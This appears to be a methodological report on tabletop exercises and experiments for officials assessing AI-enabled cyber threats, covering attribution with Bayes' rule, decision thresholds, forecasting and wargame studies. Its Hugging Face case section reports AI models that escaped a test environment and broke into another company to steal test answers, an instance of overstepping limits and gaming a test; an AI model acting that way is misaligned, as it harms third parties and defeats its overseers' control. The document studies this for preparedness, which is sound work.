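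To judge what a model adds, players need something to compare it with. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise AI companies for comparing new models mainly with earlier AI systems. They prefer to include what people can do without AI in the comparison, because a series of small steps can otherwise make a large danger look normal. For example, if four successive models each raised the number of successful attacks by 20 per cent, the total would roughly double, although no single increase would look alarming.

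### Reading a capability evaluation

Suppose a developer announces that its new model, the fictional Lantern, broke into a practice hospital network in seven out of ten attempts. Players estimate the chance that a criminal gang using Lantern could break into a real hospital's network. They then receive four cards, one at a time, and may revise their estimate after each.

| Card | What players learn | What follows |
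|---|---|---|
| Test setting | The testers switched off Lantern's safeguards and gave it a working staff password | A gang would have to get past the safeguards and obtain a password first |
| Human comparison | Professional hackers succeeded in six of ten attempts but took two days, against Lantern's three hours | Lantern saves skilled attackers time, and may matter more to unskilled ones |
| Active defenders | With a security team watching, Lantern succeeded in two of ten attempts | Hospitals with good monitoring are at less risk than the headline suggests |
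| Developer's interest | The developer sells Lantern to security firms and published the best of three test set-ups | Players should ask for the other two results and an independent repeat |

With seven successes in only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 40 and 90 per cent. Players who treat "70 per cent" as Lantern's true success rate have therefore made a mistake before they consider the cards. The drop from seven successes to two might also be chance, though that is fairly unlikely.

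An evaluation can understate or overstate the threat from an AI model. Jackson and colleagues point out that tests establish only a lower limit on what a model can do, because determined attackers may combine it with other tools. But a test without defenders can exaggerate what an attack would achieve. A model may also answer questions about hacking well and still be unable to carry out an intrusion, so a test on a simulated network is usually better evidence than a quiz.

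Like the companies that attend exercises, an AI developer can have an interest in either overstating or understating a threat. Before their planned share offerings, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Players should therefore ask which audience an announcement was for.

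OpenAI announced in the same week that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber security. Jackson and colleagues write that, under the company's framework, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The rating was about ability rather than access, and OpenAI planned to give only trusted testers the most powerful cyber capabilities at first. Players have to find out about access separately, because someone who sees only the word "critical" may assume that criminals now have such a tool.

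### Working out who is responsible

Players can practise attributing an attack with Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. In an invented case, an AI-driven intruder has broken into a company that stores data for several ministries. Based on past cases, players start with a 60 per cent probability that a state is responsible, 30 per cent that criminals are, and 10 per cent that it was a runaway AI system, meaning one that nobody directed to attack the company. Investigators then report that the intruder ignored the ministries' files and the payment system, and copied only the answers to a hacking test.

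For each explanation, players estimate how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true. They multiply this estimate by that explanation's starting probability, then divide each product by the sum of the three products.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the evidence if true | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 30% |
| Criminals | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 30% |
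| Runaway AI | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.20 | 100% |

Many people find this easier to follow as counts of cases. Out of 100 such intrusions, states would carry out 60 and leave this evidence in six. Criminals would carry out 30 and also leave it in six. Runaway AI systems would carry out ten and leave it in eight. The evidence would therefore appear in 20 intrusions, and runaway AI systems would have carried out eight of those.

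Runaway AI is now the most likely single explanation, but it is still more likely than not that a person directed the attack. The most tempting wrong answer is 80 per cent, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if an AI system has run away, not the chance that one has run away, given the evidence.

Organisers can change one number at a time to show what the answer depends on. If players start with only 1 per cent for runaway AI and 39 per cent for criminals, the same evidence raises the probability of runaway AI to about 5 per cent. A starting figure that low was easier to defend before July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, since the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

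The same method can account for a false flag. A state that has read about the Hugging Face case might steal test answers to look like a runaway AI. If that raises the chance of seeing this evidence if a state is responsible from 0.1 to 0.4, the state becomes the main suspect again, at 63 per cent, and the probability of a runaway AI falls to 21 per cent.

Players also need practice in spotting repeated evidence. Suppose a newspaper and an allied intelligence service both report the stolen test answers after getting the information from the same investigators. A player who updates a second time, as if the reports were independent, will put the probability of runaway AI at 78 per cent instead of 40.

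Nobody can measure likelihoods such as 0.1 and 0.8 precisely, so ministers should not expect a calculation to settle who attacked them. The calculation is mainly useful for showing where players disagree. Two ministers who argue about the culprit may find that they agree about the evidence and differ only in how strongly they suspected a particular state at the start. CSIS proposes lists of signs that adversaries are adopting AI, which would be more useful in an exercise if they included estimates of how often each sign appears when nothing is wrong.

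### Deciding when to act

Officials can seldom wait for certainty. A simple rule is to act when the probability of the threat, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, is greater than the cost of acting. The lowest probability that justifies acting is therefore the cost divided by the avoidable loss.

In the invented case, the government could ask AI developers to suspend tests of hacking agents for a day. This would cost €20 million and, if a runaway AI is responsible, avoid a further loss of €80 million, so the threshold is 25 per cent. The government could also block network traffic from the suspected state for a day. This would cost €50 million in lost business and, if the state is responsible, avoid a loss of €100 million, so the threshold is 50 per cent.

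| Action | Threshold | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend AI tests | 25% | 10%: do not act | 40%: act |
| Block the state's traffic | 50% | 60%: act | 30%: do not act |

The evidence reverses both decisions, even though no explanation is yet more than 50 per cent likely. A minister who waits until one culprit is more likely than not would overlook the reason to suspend the tests.

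Waiting is a third option, and players often forget to calculate its value. Suspending the tests now has an expected benefit of €12 million (40 per cent of €80 million, less the €20 million cost). If analysts could settle the question by evening, the government would pay for a suspension only if it needed one. Waiting is then better if a suspension that evening would still avoid more than €50 million of the loss.

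The rule assumes that an action costs the same whether or not the suspicion is right. That is roughly true of suspending tests, but attacking an innocent country's servers would cost far more than attacking a guilty one's. Players should therefore not use the rule to decide on retaliation without adding the cost of a mistake. The rule also treats a loss of €80 million as exactly eight times as bad as one of €10 million, and a minister may not see a threat to hospital patients that way.

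### The Hugging Face intrusion as a case

The July intrusion suits a tabletop exercise because the companies published their accounts in stages and the culprit is now publicly known. Organisers can give players each account in turn, changing the names in case some remember the news.

Players would begin with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, taking many thousands of separate actions over a weekend. It did not know which model the agents used, and thought it could be either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. The agents' software seemed to be based on a security research tool. Such a tool is consistent with a test gone wrong, but criminals can use research tools too, so players should raise the probability of runaway AI only somewhat.

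A company's denial is weak evidence until the company has searched its records. On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected, according to the timeline quoted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). On 19 July OpenAI began investigating a breach of its own test environment. A day later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were one. A government that had asked OpenAI on 16 July whether its models were responsible would probably have received an honest but mistaken denial. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the gap between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation at roughly ten days.

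On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published its own account. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do. The models escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to get them.

Players can now revise their view of what the AI can do, as well as who was responsible. OpenAI concluded that abilities seen in tests apply in the real world. The incident is strong evidence for this, because the models entered a working company that had its own defenders, although those defenders detected and stopped them. A single incident cannot show how often such an attack would succeed, and criminals did not have the unreleased model or the reduced safeguards.

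Players can learn from the later reports how early estimates of damage change. Hugging Face first described access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. By late August, according to Axios, OpenAI's technical report said that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Two independent research firms published reports the same day, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also covered what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Before seeing the developer's version, players could list what they would want from the independent firms.

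Before using the case, organisers have to define "runaway AI". OpenAI's staff had asked the models to hack test systems, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. If the definition requires that no human gave the AI any task, this case does not qualify, and the right answer to the exercise changes.

### The December cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, so governments had to judge the claim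 without published details.

Britain had already confirmed part of this. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to identify the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

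An exercise could ask players how many independent confirmations they have. The American agencies learned of the discovery from the two companies, and the NCSC learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so these are not automatically independent sources. The NCSC's technical staff may have checked the mathematics themselves, which would strengthen the evidence considerably, but Martin does not report how they established that it was valid. The two companies worked separately, but the statement does not make clear whether they found the same weakness, so their work is less conclusive than it sounds.

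Players can also consider how organisations respond to a threat. Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. That costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than a warning alone. But the NCSC did not change its timetable, which sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. That is evidence against an immediate emergency, although Whitehouse also stressed that the deadlines were not optional.

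By contrast, Anthropic's earlier *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders can easily check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code on a weaker version and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A subtle improvement like the one on AES is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

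In the December case, a government might ask a developer to recover a fresh test key without revealing how. This would work only if the attack is already practical. If the weakness reduces the effort required but the attack remains impractical, trusted specialists would have to read the method.

| Question | Hugging Face intrusion | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the capability real? | Yes, both companies' accounts support it | Very probably, but outsiders cannot check |
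| Does it work outside the test? | Yes, against one company that stopped it | Unclear, with no immediate threat according to officials |
| Who can obtain it? | In July, OpenAI's researchers | The discoverers and those they told, though other laboratories may find it too |
| What does it add? | Speed and persistence across a whole intrusion | Weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography already in use |
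| Who is responsible? | OpenAI's models, without instructions to attack Hugging Face | Nobody has reported an attack |

The timing also tests whether players can tell similar stories apart. Two days before the American warning of 2 December, Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer standards. Whitehouse said the newly confirmed discovery was "not in the same ballpark". A player who confuses the two will think the newer standards, which are the recommended replacement, are broken as well. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

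Ministers can decide what to do without settling the mathematics. The NSA saw no immediate threat but urged operators of the most sensitive networks to move faster, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, stresses the value of being able to replace any algorithm quickly. Suppose a ministry has to change its encryption by 2030, and finishing in 2027 would cost an extra €3 million. If somebody exploiting a weakness in the meantime would cause a €100 million loss that finishing early would prevent, the extra spending is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 3 per cent. The rest of the cost doesn't affect the decision because the ministry will pay it either way.

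### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts can provide feedback when a case has no secret answer, but the question must be precise enough to score. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The attack had to use AI substantially, and a government, established security firm or similar body had to link it to a state. It also had to cause measurable disruption, such as a service outage of two hours or losses above one million US dollars. Spying alone did not count, and neither did attacks in countries such as Poland and Spain, which belong to the G20 only through the European Union.

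Between 19 December 2025 and 1 July 2026, 67 people made 327 forecasts. The final crowd forecast was 4 per cent, and the event did not happen. This does not mean that AI-enabled attacks were rare, because the question required several conditions to be met at once, and an attack whose use of AI nobody noticed would have counted as a no.

The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

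| Forecast | Score if it does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0016 | 0.9216 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The crowd's excellent score of 0.0016 is weak evidence of forecasting skill. One result cannot show that 4 per cent was better calibrated than 1 or 10 per cent, and the final forecast was easy because hardly any time remained. RAND's archive includes a chart of the crowd's daily forecasts, so organisers can give players only the information available on a date such as 1 February and compare their forecasts with the crowd's from the same day.

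Brier scores also penalise forecasters only slightly for ignoring rare dangers. If 25 questions each have a true probability of 4 per cent and one of the events happens, someone who always answers 4 per cent gets an average score of 0.0384, and someone who always answers zero gets 0.04. Yet a government that relied on the zero forecasts would never prepare for such events. For rare and serious events, the organisers should also check whether a player's forecast would have led to the right precaution under the threshold rule.

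In attribution cases, organisers can add up the squared errors for all the explanations, with a lower total being better. If a state turns out to be responsible for the invented intrusion, a player who updated correctly to 30, 30 and 40 per cent scores 0.74, while one who ignored the evidence and stayed at 60, 30 and 10 scores 0.26. The second player did better by luck, so organisers should score the reasoning separately, by comparing each player's update with the one the evidence supported.

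Official warnings can be turned into questions of this kind. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Players would have to decide whether an attempted attack counts, who determines that it was AI-powered and on what date the two years end. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes an August appeal in which more than 100 companies refer to a "limited window". That phrase is harder to convert because almost any outcome would fit it.

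### Risk thresholds as a network of probabilities

AI companies have set thresholds for when a model's hacking ability requires stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues find many of them too vague to apply. Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, for example, whereas the developer Magic's included a tenfold reduction in the cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An exercise can quickly show whether a threshold is too vague. If players given the same test results disagree about whether Amazon's threshold has been met but agree about Magic's, the wording is probably the problem, though a precise threshold can still be set at the wrong level.

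Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks as a better basis. Each node in these diagrams is a variable, such as how convincing fraudulent emails are, with a probability for each possible state. Arrows show which variables affect others. When new evidence changes one node, the network recalculates the rest by the same rule as in the attribution example. Officials can also work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes, or change each input in turn to see which most affects the outcome.

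One invented example is a small network for phishing, in which attackers trick people with fraudulent messages. Staff fall for 20 per cent of convincing messages and 5 per cent of the others. The normal filter lets through 10 per cent of all messages, and an improved one lets through 5 per cent.

| Situation | Messages sent | Messages past the filter | Share that are convincing | Staff deceived |
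|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 95 |
| AI writes the messages | 10,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 170 |
| AI writes them, improved filter | 10,000 | 500 | 80% | 85 |
| AI also triples the number, improved filter | 30,000 | 1,500 | 80% | 255 |

If a government set its limit at 150, the better messages would push the number above it, the improved filter would bring it back below, and the larger volume would push it above again. A test of how well the model writes would show only part of this. Players can also question the structure of the diagram. If convincing messages get past the filter more easily, an arrow is missing between those two nodes, and the figures in the table are too low.

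A network still needs data, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that information on AI-enabled incidents is scarce, that industry reports may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that someone has to keep the network up to date. They suggest checking whether it covers the important variables and would have predicted later incidents. They leave the decision about how much risk is intolerable to society, however good the network is.

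*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, covering the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Nine cyber security experts estimated AI's effect for one of the models, discussed their differences and then estimated again. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and spread further apart as the AI's test tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions for now, but think publishing numbers helps experts pinpoint where they disagree.

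Exercises can use networks for the same purpose. Each player fills in the nodes privately, and the group spends its time on the node with the widest range of answers. Because the experts disagreed, organisers who want to use expert opinion as the answer key should show players the full range of estimates. An average can hide how far apart the experts were. An AI model is not a safe substitute for the experts either. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts predicted less total risk than human experts and expressed less uncertainty.

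### Handling the material safely

To judge an incident, a minister needs to know how fast the intruders moved, what they took, how investigators know this and how sure they are. The organisers of an exercise for officials can therefore leave out working attack code, commands, passwords, the names of unpatched products and the order of technical steps. They can also use fictional models and companies to avoid accusing a real developer of something that happened only in the scenario.

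Removing details may also remove a clue needed to reach the right answer. To check for this, one specialist can judge the full evidence and another the sanitised version. If they reach clearly different conclusions, the organisers need to restore the missing clue in general terms, for example by replacing a line of code with a statement that the intruders' software resembled a research tool.

Officials who want to see an AI agent at work can usually learn enough from a recording. A live demonstration needs a network disconnected from the internet and all real systems, and a technical team that can stop it. OpenAI believed its July test environment was highly isolated, so organisers should not assume that a laptop in a conference room is safe. Organisers who analyse real incident data should keep it on their own machines. Hugging Face did this when it used an open-weight model to study the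 intrusion, which kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. It had first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the material.

The December case needs further care because the missing details are what an attacker would want. Players should judge the claim from the public statements, without trying to guess which algorithms are weak. Officials with classified knowledge should not play it, since even their surprise at a wrong answer could reveal something. Every page of a fictional warning should carry the word "exercise", because a leaked memo about broken encryption could frighten investors who don't know it is invented.

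### Whether practice improves judgement

The best evidence comes from general forecasting. In tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community in the 2010s, psychologists including Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock gave some volunteers less than an hour of training in probability. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of a control group. The gain was modest, but the training was short, and the questions had clear answers, as they do in a well-designed case pack.

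But those volunteers were forecasting political and economic events, often over months, and could look things up. A minister judging an intrusion has perhaps twenty minutes, contradictory advice and a political interest in the answer. There seems to be no comparable evidence on senior officials judging AI-enabled attacks. It is also unclear whether practice on sanitised cases prepares people for real intelligence, which includes irrelevant detail and may not contain the answer.

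Organisers can collect some evidence by keeping every player's written probabilities, but they will need many sessions. Ten players who each judge the same six cases produce 60 judgements but only six outcomes, so one surprising case could spoil everybody's score.

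## What experiments and repeated sessions can prove

Ministers in an exercise might learn that an AI agent is behind an attack and then disconnect 40 hospitals. One session cannot show whether the news changed their decision, because nobody sees what the same ministers would have done without the news. Researchers can get closer to an answer by running the same game with many groups and changing one thing between groups.

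### Turning a game into an experiment

The organisers of the hospital exercise could prepare two versions of an intelligence report, one describing the intruders as people and the other as an AI agent. They would draw lots to decide which version each group receives, so that cautious and bold groups are equally likely to get either one. They would keep everything else the same, including the facilitator's script and the form on which each group marks its decision. If far more of the groups with the AI version disconnect the hospitals than of the groups with the other version, the report is probably the reason.

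Comparing two versions of an exercise takes many groups. If 30 per cent of groups would disconnect the hospitals after one report and 60 per cent after the other, organisers need about 42 groups for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With five players in a group, that is 420 people across both versions. Payne points out that AI models can play thousands of games where human experiments would cost too much, but the results then describe the models rather than human players.

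Experimenters also give up some realism to keep groups comparable. In the main experiments on cyber conflict, players face no live opponent and never see the consequences of their choices.

An event in which each team played only once shows why repetition matters. In December 2023, a human team and an AI team each played the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). The institute's staff played China against both. China backed down against the more aggressive human team and invaded when it faced the more cautious AI, according to the institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report on Findings* (2024). The same few staff members chose both endings and might have chosen differently the next day, so the two games are weak evidence that firmness deters China.

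Random assignment gives an experiment internal validity, meaning it can show that one thing caused another within the study. It does not improve external validity, the extent to which the result holds for other people and for real events.

### Cyber weapons in a nuclear crisis

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a three-hour game with 580 players in 115 teams at the US Naval War College, at Harvard, and in Norway, Thailand and Argentina, among other places. Each team played the cabinet of Our State, whose equally strong neighbour, Other State, also has nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

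The researchers randomly varied whether each team had an exploit and whether it had a vulnerability. The exploit was a way to break into Other State's nuclear command network, and it would probably stop a launch. The vulnerability meant that Other State could do the same to the team. Some teams had only one of these, and others had both or neither.

| | Exploit only | Both | Vulnerability only | Neither |
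|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, first crisis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second crisis | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The teams that had only the vulnerability never struck first, although many scholars had expected vulnerable governments to do so for fear of losing the ability to strike at all. Many of their players reported that the vulnerability made them more restrained. The exploit was more dangerous, because players who thought they could switch off the enemy's arsenal were more willing to plan air or naval attacks to destroy it. Worryingly, vulnerability also led some teams to give junior commanders the authority to launch, or to automate the decision.

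The 580 players behind these percentages made only 115 joint decisions in the first crisis, and fewer in the second because some teams did not play it. If the four groups were about the same size, 21 per cent is at most six teams and 11 per cent at most three. Chance is unlikely to explain why some teams with the exploit used nuclear weapons and no team without it did. But it could easily explain the difference between 21 and 11 per cent, and the difference in alerts during the first crisis.

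Schneider and colleagues made the exploit and the vulnerability more powerful than real ones probably are. They reasoned that if even a near-perfect cyber weapon changed nothing, weaker ones would not matter either. This strengthens their finding that vulnerability did not drive teams to strike first, but it weakens the finding about the exploit, because players who went on the attack with a weapon that would probably work might have held back with one they doubted. The experiment also assumed that an attack on a command network was feasible, while *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later paper, argues that this depends on the network's structure.

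The game did not include AI-enabled attacks, but its most relevant lesson for officials planning for them is about confidence. A government that believes AI has given it a decisive cyber weapon might behave like the teams that had the exploit.

### The dispute over cyber operations as a way out

*What Do We Know about Cyber Escalation?* (2019), a brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports a survey experiment on escalation by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano. Jensen later co-wrote CSIS's account of the Red Kraken game. The polling company YouGov presented about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel with a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, Green and Purple. Each respondent received one of four versions at random, which differed in whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether the possible responses included cyber operations.

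Few people chose to escalate: 9.9 per cent of Americans, 15.8 per cent of Russians and 5.5 per cent of Israelis. The version made little difference. Among Americans, for example, the share ranged from 8 to 11 per cent across versions, no more than chance would produce in groups of about 250. Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations are not inherently escalatory and offer governments an "offramp" from a crisis.

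The survey is reasonable evidence for the first conclusion, at least about the public's initial reaction, but much weaker evidence for the second. Under its table of the four versions, the brief reports a highly significant chi-square statistic of 108.6, which measures how far answers depart from what chance would produce. Comparing only the three countries, without regard to version, gives the same figure. The statistic therefore shows that Americans, Russians and Israelis answered differently, but is no evidence that cyber operations affected anyone's answer.

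In *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?* (2021), an essay for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Fischerkeller found a more basic problem with Jensen and Valeriano's study. Participants chose whether to calm the crisis, respond in proportion or escalate before they saw the possible responses, so having cyber options could not have changed that choice. Those who chose to calm it then picked from options the researchers had already labelled as calming. Nobody played the other country, which might have seen those actions as an attack, and Jensen and Valeriano had left that question open.

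Fischerkeller also describes six crisis games that American officials and experts played at the Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional strikes, and they often said they feared escalation. The Atlantic Council published a version of his essay, which criticizes the think tank's own brief, as *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* (2022).

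Small details of a scenario can also affect the answer. In a survey experiment with 800 people, described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), respondents chose to limit escalation about 43 per cent of the time, but this seemed to depend on the country's type of regime. A policy exercise that uses one invented country cannot show whether responses depend on regime type.

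### Experiments that vary AI

Experiments that vary AI itself are rarer, and two recent ones concern weapons and targets rather than cyber attacks. In the human part of *Human vs. Machine*, 214 security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a simulated crisis near Taiwan. The researchers randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon and how well its crew was trained, but neither had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. In the second move, after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, the researchers varied whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo, and this did affect what the teams chose.

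With about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, so it does not show that officials do not care how reliable an AI system is. If half of the teams with an inaccurate weapon chose a particular action, about 86 per cent of those with an accurate one would have had to choose it for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

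In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how people use advice from AI. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After each first answer, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it had been thoroughly tested, and whether its advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

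The cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to them, but they switched almost twice as often when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested. This is encouraging for anyone who briefs officials on an AI system's track record.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain why cadets and the public differed, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the public had more reason to take advice because they were often guessing. In the practice rounds they identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, little better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI. The experiment randomly assigned who received advice from an AI system but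 not who attended West Point, so it cannot separate the effect of training from these other differences.

### Whether students and the public decide as officials do

Senior officials are scarce, so researchers often use students or members of the public in their place. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. In only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12 per cent, did the two groups react differently to the same experimental change, after a correction for the number of tests. This suggests that students or members of the public can usually stand in for officials.

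Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result, that elites and the public react similarly in experiments, survived most of their checks. But most of the experimental changes had hardly affected anybody, which would make the two groups look alike. In the 30 cases where the change clearly affected the elites, the public reacted differently in 19 (63 per cent).

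The true figure is probably in between. Choosing cases where elites reacted strongly also favours cases where chance exaggerated their reaction, so 63 per cent is probably too high. Guntermann and Lenz also found that elites and citizens who received no experimental treatment made similar choices, with a correlation of 0.87. The two groups may therefore start from similar opinions but respond differently to new information, which makes up most of an exercise.

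A ministry can sensibly use students to test whether a briefing is clear or a form works. It should be more careful about assuming that an intelligence report that sways students will also sway a minister. Researchers can study real officials. Peez's paired experiment on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for example, included 253 staff from the US executive branch. There seems to be no comparable study of how officials and the public judge AI-enabled cyber attacks.

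### What four sessions can show

An ordinary policy exercise has very little internal validity, because every group receives the same briefing and there is no comparison group. If officials ask a developer for help, the organisers cannot tell whether the open-weight model, the facilitator's question or something unrelated prompted the request. External validity can be better in one respect, since the players may be the people who would handle a real crisis. However, they face an invented attack for two hours, and their decisions have no real consequences.

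Repeating a session unchanged shows which reactions recur, but not what causes them. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, and Smith and colleagues report which points arose in "all exercises" and which in two. Four sessions are too few to show that nearly every group of officials would raise a point, though readers may take "all exercises" to mean that.

If a point would arise in a share *p* of all possible sessions, the chance that it arises in four out of four is *p* × *p* × *p* × *p*. When *p* is 40 per cent, that chance is about 2.5 per cent, the usual limit for the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. A point that arises in all four sessions could therefore still be one that most groups would not raise.

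| Sessions in which the point arose | 95 per cent interval for all such sessions |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 to 60% |
| 1 of 4 | 1 to 81% |
| 2 of 4 | 7 to 93% |
| 4 of 4 | 40 to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69 to 100% |
| 36 of 36 | 90 to 100% |

The intervals for two and four sessions overlap so much that the difference is weak evidence that one point is more common. A point that nobody raised could still arise in more than half of future sessions. RAND seems aware of the problem, because it plans to wait until a scenario has been run enough times to look for trends and judge which policies are best.

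Counting players instead of sessions makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The four runs had 50 players, but people in one room hear the same arguments, so their answers may be similar. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation that is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. For groups of 12 or 13, the 50 players provide about as much evidence as 11 independent people if the correlation is 0.3, and as much as four if it is 1.

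Even these intervals are valid only if the organisers drew sessions at random from all the groups that might face such a crisis. RAND chose its guests largely for their connection to AI policy. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but an interval reflects only chance variation and cannot correct for who was invited. A hundred sessions with similar guests would produce a narrow interval around the views of that group.

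Organisers can learn more from a small series of sessions by starting each one with a modest experiment. Half of the players, chosen at random, might read that an AI agent carried out the attack, while the other half read that people did. Each player would write down a decision before anyone speaks. Ten sessions of 12 players would give 120 independent answers, enough for a good chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 55 per cent in the share choosing a particular option. The facilitator would then give everyone the same information and continue the session as usual.

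### Where errors come from

A briefing can suggest an idea to players even when it tells them to disregard it. In the experiment by Schneider and colleagues, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included an attack on the enemy's nuclear command network in their plans for the second crisis. The researchers see this as a sign of overconfidence, which it may be, but the handout given to every team may also have suggested the idea. Even players whose handout ruled out such an attack learned from it that attacks of this kind existed. In a policy exercise, organisers can reduce the problem by first describing only the damage and asking players what they would want to know, and only then mentioning AI, shutdowns or a suspect.

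A group's decision may also be the decision of its most confident member. In an exercise for officials, six people may quietly disagree with a former deputy secretary. One player in the nuclear game reported the opposite, being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. That team's plan did not show that its leader had wanted to use them. If players write down their views before and after the discussion, the organisers can report both the group's recommendation and how many people privately supported it.

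Low stakes are harder to fix. The West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks, and a minister in an exercise risks at most embarrassment. Schneider and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling's recollection that players came to treat a game as something that was real or could be. Long sessions and detailed scenarios probably help, but players still know that nobody will die. This could make them bolder than in a real crisis, or more willing to choose the option that looks responsible. Organisers cannot simply adjust for the error because they do not know its direction.

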